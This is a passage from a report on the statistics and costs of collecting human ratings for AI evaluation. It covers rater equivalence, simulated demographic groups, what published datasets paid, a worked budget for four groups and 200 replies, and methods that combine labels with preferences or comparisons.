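A pilot is therefore worthwhile when earlier, fully labeled data from a similar task show that it reduces the error enough, counting the pilot's labels as part of the budget. Without such data, the study recommends proportional sampling from five to ten bins and no pilot. Small budgets need fewer bins. With 100 labels and ten bins in each of four task groups, 30 of the 40 bins got only two labels, and five bins per group gave a lower error. A rater study that bins items separately for each demographic group can also end up with too few labels per bin.

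### How many raters a model is worth

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines a model's rater equivalence as the size of the smallest human panel whose combined answers score as well as the model's. For models that predict how people answer, the paper measures this by holding out one rater per item and using the other raters to predict that person's answer. It repeats this with panels of one, two, three and more raters to find the smallest panel that matches the model.

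A program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 raters when its probabilities were adjusted to match observed frequencies, and 4.24 before the adjustment. The uncertainty is wide because, beyond a few raters, each additional rater improves the panel's predictions only slightly. Net votes on Reddit were worth 2.39 raters at predicting which of two images a person would prefer, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes. A program that predicted whether people would find news events credible was worth 0.48 of a rater.

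Even the best of these results leaves estimates for individual items uncertain. An estimate from eight human raters has a margin of error of about 35 points at a 50% share. Rater equivalence is also an average over a collection of items, so it doesn't provide a margin of error for a particular item.

The number of raters a model is worth also depends on the group. A model worth eight raters for the general public may be worth less than one for a minority, so Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating this number separately for each subgroup. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) similarly compares models' estimates of a subgroup's average rating with averages of one to ten ratings by its own members.

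Combining many models may add little, because they often make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that a large panel of AI judges can provide only as much information as a few independent ones. For example, if the errors of 32 judges have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect formula gives an effective sample size of about three.

### Replacing raters with simulated groups

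Some methods use no human ratings of the question. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a country's population would answer a survey. It always groups the population by age and gender, along with other characteristics that a language model selects as relevant to the question, such as religion or education. It then writes several perspectives for each group, predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective, and averages the results.

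Wu and colleagues compared these distributions with real survey results for 2,088 questions in 131 countries. The average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.27 to 0.29, depending on the language model, versus 0.32 to 0.42 when they asked the model to answer for the country. That is a clear improvement, but 0.27 is still large. On a question with two answers, it is about the distance between a 50/50 split and an 80/20 or 85/15 split, depending on the base of the logarithm. The answers of ten randomly chosen people would on average be closer to the true distribution, even on a question with four equally common answers.

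Wu and colleagues also compared one language model's predictions for demographic subgroups with individual survey responses. The average distance was 0.27 for subgroups and 0.21 for the corresponding countries. Some of the subgroup distance may be noise in the survey data, because narrow combinations of age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity often have few respondents.

Giving every simulated group equal weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by their estimated population share. Population weights should be more accurate if the group distributions and population shares are correct, but Wu and colleagues found that groups with larger weights tended to have larger errors, which helps explain the result.

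Repeating the simulation gives a false impression of precision. The average distance between simulated and human answers was about 0.27, with a standard deviation of at most 0.002 over three runs. Simulating more people would reduce the variation between runs but would not reveal this error. Mehrotra and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 each annotator's age, gender and education and had it answer in that person's place. For offensiveness, the resulting intervals contained the age group's average only 13% of the time, because they were narrow and centered on the wrong value.

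Past distances between simulated distributions and survey results can't provide a confidence interval for a new item either. They would show how large errors tend to be if the item were drawn at random from the same collection of questions, but a new chatbot conversation is not. Even if the average error is small, the error for this item or this group could be large. Wu and colleagues warn that their simulated distributions should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected. A researcher can still use them as the predictions $f_i$ in the correction formula, which uses a random sample of human ratings to determine how useful they are.

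## What real collections have cost, and a budget worked through

Model predictions can reduce the number of human ratings a study needs, but a group's answers to a particular item still have to come from members of that group. The number of these answers a study can afford depends on the full cost of each rating, which includes more than the hourly wage.

### What the money pays for

A study pays for items, for raters and for ratings. Suppose it has $N$ items and keeps the work of $R$ raters, who judge $m$ items each. The researchers discard the work of a share $d$ of the people they pay, and the recruitment platform adds a fraction $f$ to everyone's earnings as its fee. The total cost is then

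$$N\,c_{\text{item}}+\frac{1+f}{1-d}\;R\,\left(c_{\text{rater}}+m\,c_{\text{rating}}\right).$$

**Items.** *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) took its comments from two older collections, so they cost nothing to write. DICES cost more because it needed people to write the conversations and experts to judge how harmful they were. For a survey in five countries, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) prepared three contrasting replies to each of 60 prompts and hired professional translators for four languages.

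Saving money on items can waste the money spent on raters. When Zhang and Milli's team sampled four replies independently from one model, the set included a reply with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values together raised this to 60%. If all four replies are secular, adding raters won't reveal how many people would have preferred a religious one.

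Each new rater costs money before the first rating, because they must read a consent form and instructions and answer questions about themselves. Some studies add training or a screening test. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The paper cites a poll in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. If the same share passed the screening, finding 1,002 participants meant screening about 1,730 people.

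**Discarded work.** If the DICES team paid the 19 raters it dropped, each usable rater cost 18% more than one rater's pay. HUMAINE, the comparison of 28 AI models, removed less than 1.6% of its participants, each after three warnings from an AI monitor about low effort. D3 also lost single ratings when people said they did not understand a comment. This happened with about 6% of comments in North America and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa, so equal quotas don't quite produce equal numbers of ratings.

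### Why small groups cost more per rater

If a group makes up a share $s$ of the people who see a study, the researcher has to screen about $1/s$ people to find one member. At £9 an hour, a one-minute screening costs 15p per person. Finding one member therefore costs 30p for a group that makes up half of the pool, £3 for a 5% group, and £15 for an intersection of groups that makes up 1%. That £15 is twice what the person would then earn for 50 minutes of rating.

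Platforms that already hold their members' demographic profiles make this search almost free, until they run out of members from the group. D3's researchers wanted at least 100 people per country but fell short in South Korea and Qatar. They also wanted at least 15% of each region's raters to be 50 or older, but got 13% in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited through Prolific and tried to represent every world region similarly, yet 94% of their Middle Eastern participants came from Israel. Huang's team could not set a quota for race because their survey company did not track it.

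Wages differ too. Zhang and Milli's team also built Community Alignment, a collection of preferences between chatbot replies. Its annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

Overlapping quotas save money because one comparison can count towards several strata. The totals for HUMAINE's 22 overlapping strata add up to between 41,000 and 58,000 comparisons, but the project collected only about 24,000. Separate samples for each stratum would have cost roughly twice as much.

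### What published collections paid

The last column of the table is the hourly rate multiplied by the typical time, excluding fees. "Withheld" marks a figure the researchers declined to publish, and a dash marks any other missing figure.

| Collection | Raters | Items | Ratings per item | Hourly pay | Time | Estimated pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations | 104 (of 123) | 350 | 104 | withheld | – | withheld |
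| D3 | 4,309 | 4,554 | at least 24 | "above market rates" | 13 minutes for 40 items | – |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 | 1 | £9 | 70 minutes per person | £15,750 |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | about 24,000 | 1 | £9 | 15 minutes per comparison | £54,000 |
| Community Alignment, shared prompts | 3,603 in the whole dataset | 2,582 | at least 10 | $28–90 | – | – |
| Five-country survey | 15,000 | 60 | about 5,000 | – | – | – |
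| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | 275 | about 139 | – | – | – |

The HUMAINE estimate of £54,000 is based on Petrova and colleagues' figures. At £9 an hour, their median of about 15 minutes gives £2.25 per comparison. Some participants must have taken much longer than the median, so the true total is probably higher. PRISM participants earned about £10.50 each for a survey and five or six conversations, or just under £2 per conversation.

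Homan and colleagues don't give the hourly wage or total spending for DICES, citing "global privacy concerns", and say only that the contractors' pay complied with living wage laws. As a rough guess, if each of the 350 conversations took two minutes, a rater worked for nearly 12 hours, and paying all 123 people £9 an hour would have cost about £12,900. The two minutes are an assumption, and with 16 safety questions per conversation the real figure could easily be higher.

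D3 raters took about 20 seconds per comment, the fastest pace in the table. At £9 an hour, all their rating time would have cost about £8,400. That is roughly half of PRISM's total, even though D3 had almost three times as many people.

### What these collections can show about one item

The next table gives the margin of error on a single item at a 50% share, first for everyone who judged it and then for the smallest group. These margins are valid only if each panel is a random sample.

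| Collection | Margin for all raters | Smallest group on one item | Margin for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | ±9.6 points | 13 multiracial raters | ±27 |
| D3 | ±20 | 3 raters from one region | ±57 |
| Community Alignment, shared prompts | ±31 | 5 women or 5 men, if evenly split | ±44 |
| Five-country survey | ±1.4 | 1,000 people in one country, if the samples are equal | ±3.1 |
| Collective Constitutional AI | ±8.3 | about 49 voters from the smaller opinion group | ±14 |
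| PRISM and HUMAINE | no useful estimate | 1 rater | no useful estimate |

D3's margin of error for one region spans the whole rating scale, and estimates for smaller groups are even less precise. The 53 people over 50 from sub-Saharan Africa judged 40 comments each, so there was less than one rating from this group for every two comments in the dataset.

Most of these collections had other aims. PRISM and HUMAINE collected many conversations with one judge each. Even so, HUMAINE's smallest stratum has a margin of only about 2.3 points for a share averaged over all its comparisons. The five-country survey instead gathered 300,000 answers on very few items, with the polling firm YouGov showing each participant 20 of the 60 prompts.

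Collective Constitutional AI shows how a margin of error can affect a decision. The participants fell into two opinion groups, and Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The cutoff for including a statement in the chatbot's rules worked out at 0.723, which is what a statement gets if 85% of each group agrees. With about 90 votes from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one, a score near the cutoff has a margin of about 0.11. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably decided whether many of the statements near the cutoff went in. (The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the 1,002 participants, so the split of the votes is approximate.)

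### A budget for four groups and 200 items

Suppose a developer has 200 chatbot replies and wants to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, what share of each of four groups would call each reply unsafe.

1. A margin of 10 points takes 97 raters per group, assuming the worst case of a 50% share.
2. Four groups and 200 items then need 97 × 4 × 200 = 77,600 ratings.
3. If each person judges 50 items, that takes 1,552 raters, or 388 per group. The developer can divide the replies into four batches of 50 and give each batch to 97 people from every group.
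4. At one minute per rating and £9 an hour, a rating costs 15p. The ratings cost £11,640 altogether, which is £7.50 per rater or about £58 per reply.

The result is 800 estimated shares, and about 40 of their 95% intervals will miss the true value. The difference between two groups on one reply has a margin of error of 14 points. A true gap of 20 points has an 80% chance of reaching significance without correction for the 1,200 possible comparisons, and a lower chance with it.

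The full cost is higher. The next table assumes that one of the four groups makes up 5% of the pool, that the platform has no profiles for finding that group's members, and that the researcher discards the work of about one recruit in ten. The 25% fee and the £5 per reply are also illustrative.

| Expense | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that the study keeps | 77,600 × 15p | £11,640 |
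| Five minutes of consent form, instructions and personal questions | 1,552 × 75p | £1,164 |
| Pay for discarded raters | 176 × £8.25 | £1,452 |
| Screening for the 5% group | 8,640 × 15p | £1,296 |
| Platform fee | 25% of £15,552 | £3,888 |
| Preparing and checking the replies | 200 × £5 | £1,000 |
| Total | | £20,440 |

The total is about 75% more than the cost of the ratings alone. The other three groups need no separate screening budget, because screening for the 5% group finds more than enough of their members.

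The time per rating matters more than any of these extras. At 20 seconds per rating, as in D3, the ratings would cost £3,880 instead of £11,640. If each judgment required a 15-minute conversation, as in HUMAINE, they would cost £174,600. At Community Alignment's wages, one-minute ratings would cost between $36,000 and $116,000.

### The same budget for other goals

The next table changes the goal but keeps the price at 15p per rating. Its last column adds the 75p that each rater costs before they start rating, but no other extras.

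| Goal | Ratings per item and group | Raters | Ratings | Cost of ratings | With start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item and group, ±10 points | 97 | 1,552 | 77,600 | £11,640 | £12,804 |
| Each item and group, ±5 | 385 | 6,160 | 308,000 | £46,200 | £50,820 |
| ±10 with pooling, groups 10 points apart | 79 | 1,264 | 63,200 | £9,480 | £10,428 |
| ±10 with pooling, groups 5 points apart | 48 | 768 | 38,400 | £5,760 | £6,336 |
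| Group averages, ±10, 50 items per rater | 6 | 96 | 4,800 | £720 | £792 |
| Group averages, ±10, 5 items per rater | 1 | 160 | 800 | £120 | £240 |
| Group averages, ±5, 50 items per rater | 34 | 544 | 27,200 | £4,080 | £4,488 |
| Group averages, ±5, 5 items per rater | 5 | 800 | 4,000 | £600 | £1,200 |

For a margin of 5 points, the study would need 1,540 people from each group and 308,000 ratings, about as many as the answers in the five-country survey. Without profiles, finding enough people from a 5% group would mean screening more than 30,000, and the developer might run out of members to screen before it had spent its budget.

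The pooled rows assume that the four groups' shares on an item vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 10 or 5 points, and that the researcher knows this standard deviation. Pooling saves 19% of the ratings at 10 points and half of them at 5. A developer who wants to find replies on which one group differs sharply from the others should probably pay for the unpooled version, because pooled estimates are least reliable for those replies.

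**Group averages.** The study costs far less if the developer only wants to know how often each group finds such replies unsafe. These rows use the variance components from the earlier pilot example, where the correlation is 0.2 between two ratings by the same person and also between two ratings of the same item. The averages are for all replies of this kind, and the 200 replies are a random sample of them.

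Having each person judge 50 items is wasteful for this goal. The two-stage formula for items and ratings also works for raters and their ratings. With 75p per rater and 15p per rating, the best number of items per person is

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{75}{15}\cdot\frac{1-0.2}{0.2}}\approx 4.5.$$

If each person rates five items, 40 people from each group are enough for a margin of 10 points, and each reply needs only one rating per group. For the 5% group, where screening raises the cost of a new rater to £3.75, 10 items per person is best.

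The number of items each person rates affects the cost much less when the goal is to estimate single items. The developer needs 97 ratings per reply from the 5% group, whichever members give them. If 97 people judged all 200 replies, instead of 388 people judging 50 each, the wages for rating would stay the same, but recruiting 291 fewer people would save about £1,100 before fees and discards. However, each person would have to work for 3 hours and 20 minutes, and tired people may rate carelessly. The margin for the group's average would also rise from 3.9 to 5.4 points.

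### Labels or preferences

So far, this report has assumed that every judgment costs the same. Some kinds are cheaper than others, and two papers from 2026 work out how to divide a budget between the different kinds.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a researcher who has two free AI predictions for every case. The researcher can pay a person for the true label, or pay less for a preference, meaning a judgment of which prediction is closer to the truth. The paper's method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), first uses a fully labeled batch to estimate how much labels and preferences would each reduce the variance of the final estimate. It then sets the probability that each new case gets a label, a preference or neither, and uses the labels and preferences collected to correct the predictions, much as prediction-powered inference does.

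For an average, their rule for when to buy preferences is simple. Let $u$ be the variance of the true labels that the predictions leave unexplained, and let $v$ be the part of $u$ that a preference would explain. If a label costs $c$ times as much as a preference, the best budget includes some preferences whenever

$$c>\frac{u}{v}.$$

Suppose the predictions leave 60% of the variance unexplained and preferences would explain a quarter of that 60%. Preferences are then worth buying if a label costs more than four times as much as a preference.

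Passing this test doesn't guarantee a large saving. When there are plenty of unlabeled cases, the best mix has a variance of

$$\frac{\left(\sqrt{(u-v)(c-1)}+\sqrt v\right)^2}{u\,c}$$

relative to spending the whole budget on labels. In the example, the reduction is 4% if labels cost ten times as much as preferences and 17% if they cost a hundred times as much. It can never exceed 25%, the share of the unexplained variance that preferences explain.

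Dong and colleagues also prove that preferences can't replace labels entirely. As the share of labeled cases approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit, unless preferences contain all the information that labels do. If both predictions are too low, for example, people can pick the better one every time without revealing how far off it is.

One test of PCAL used 5,512 online requests with human politeness scores to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". In the paper's highlighted results, a label costs 100 times as much as a preference. At that price ratio, PCAL gave clearly narrower intervals than buying only labels, and its intervals contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended.

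The test favors preferences. Each "true" score is the average of five people's ratings, so a price ratio near five might be realistic, but the ratios in the politeness experiments ran from 20 to 200. The researchers also calculated the preferences from the scores instead of collecting them from people, so the preferences lack the mistakes people would make. The method also began with 1,000 labeled requests that it did not use in the final estimate, and the stated budget does not include their cost.

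For "safe or unsafe" ratings, this kind of preference gives the same information as the rating and takes at least as much thought. If one model predicts a 20% probability of "unsafe" and another predicts 40%, a person who finds the reply unsafe will pick the second, and a person who finds it safe will pick the first. Preferences can only help with finer scales, where choosing the closer of two predictions is easier than giving an exact score.

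### Ratings or comparisons between items

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons between two items. The aim is to find the best $k$ items in a large pool, such as the best few of many job applicants or AI models. Each item $i$ has an unknown quality $\theta_i$, and the probability that a person prefers it to item $j$ is

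$$\Phi\left(\beta_1(\theta_i-\theta_j)\right),$$

where $\beta_1$ is the precision of comparisons. A rating works the same way, except that it compares the item with a fixed standard $\theta_0$ and has its own precision $\beta_0$.

After each answer, their algorithm updates its estimates and looks for the judgment that would most reduce the expected selection error per pound spent. It concentrates on items near the boundary between the best $k$ and the rest. Ratings are more useful early on, because a few of them can separate good items from bad ones, while a random pair would often consist of two bad items. Comparisons become more useful later, for ordering the items still in contention. In simulations, the method did better than the few existing alternatives.

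A developer could use it to pick the 20 worst of 200 replies for closer study, but not to estimate what share of a group finds each one unsafe. Comparisons contain no information about the items' average quality. Goldberger and Rudi designed their algorithm to ignore that average, because raising every item's quality equally does not change which ones are best. But estimating a response distribution requires it, since people may overwhelmingly prefer one reply to another and still consider both unsafe. The model also gives all evaluators the same standard and precision, so it treats disagreement between groups as noise.
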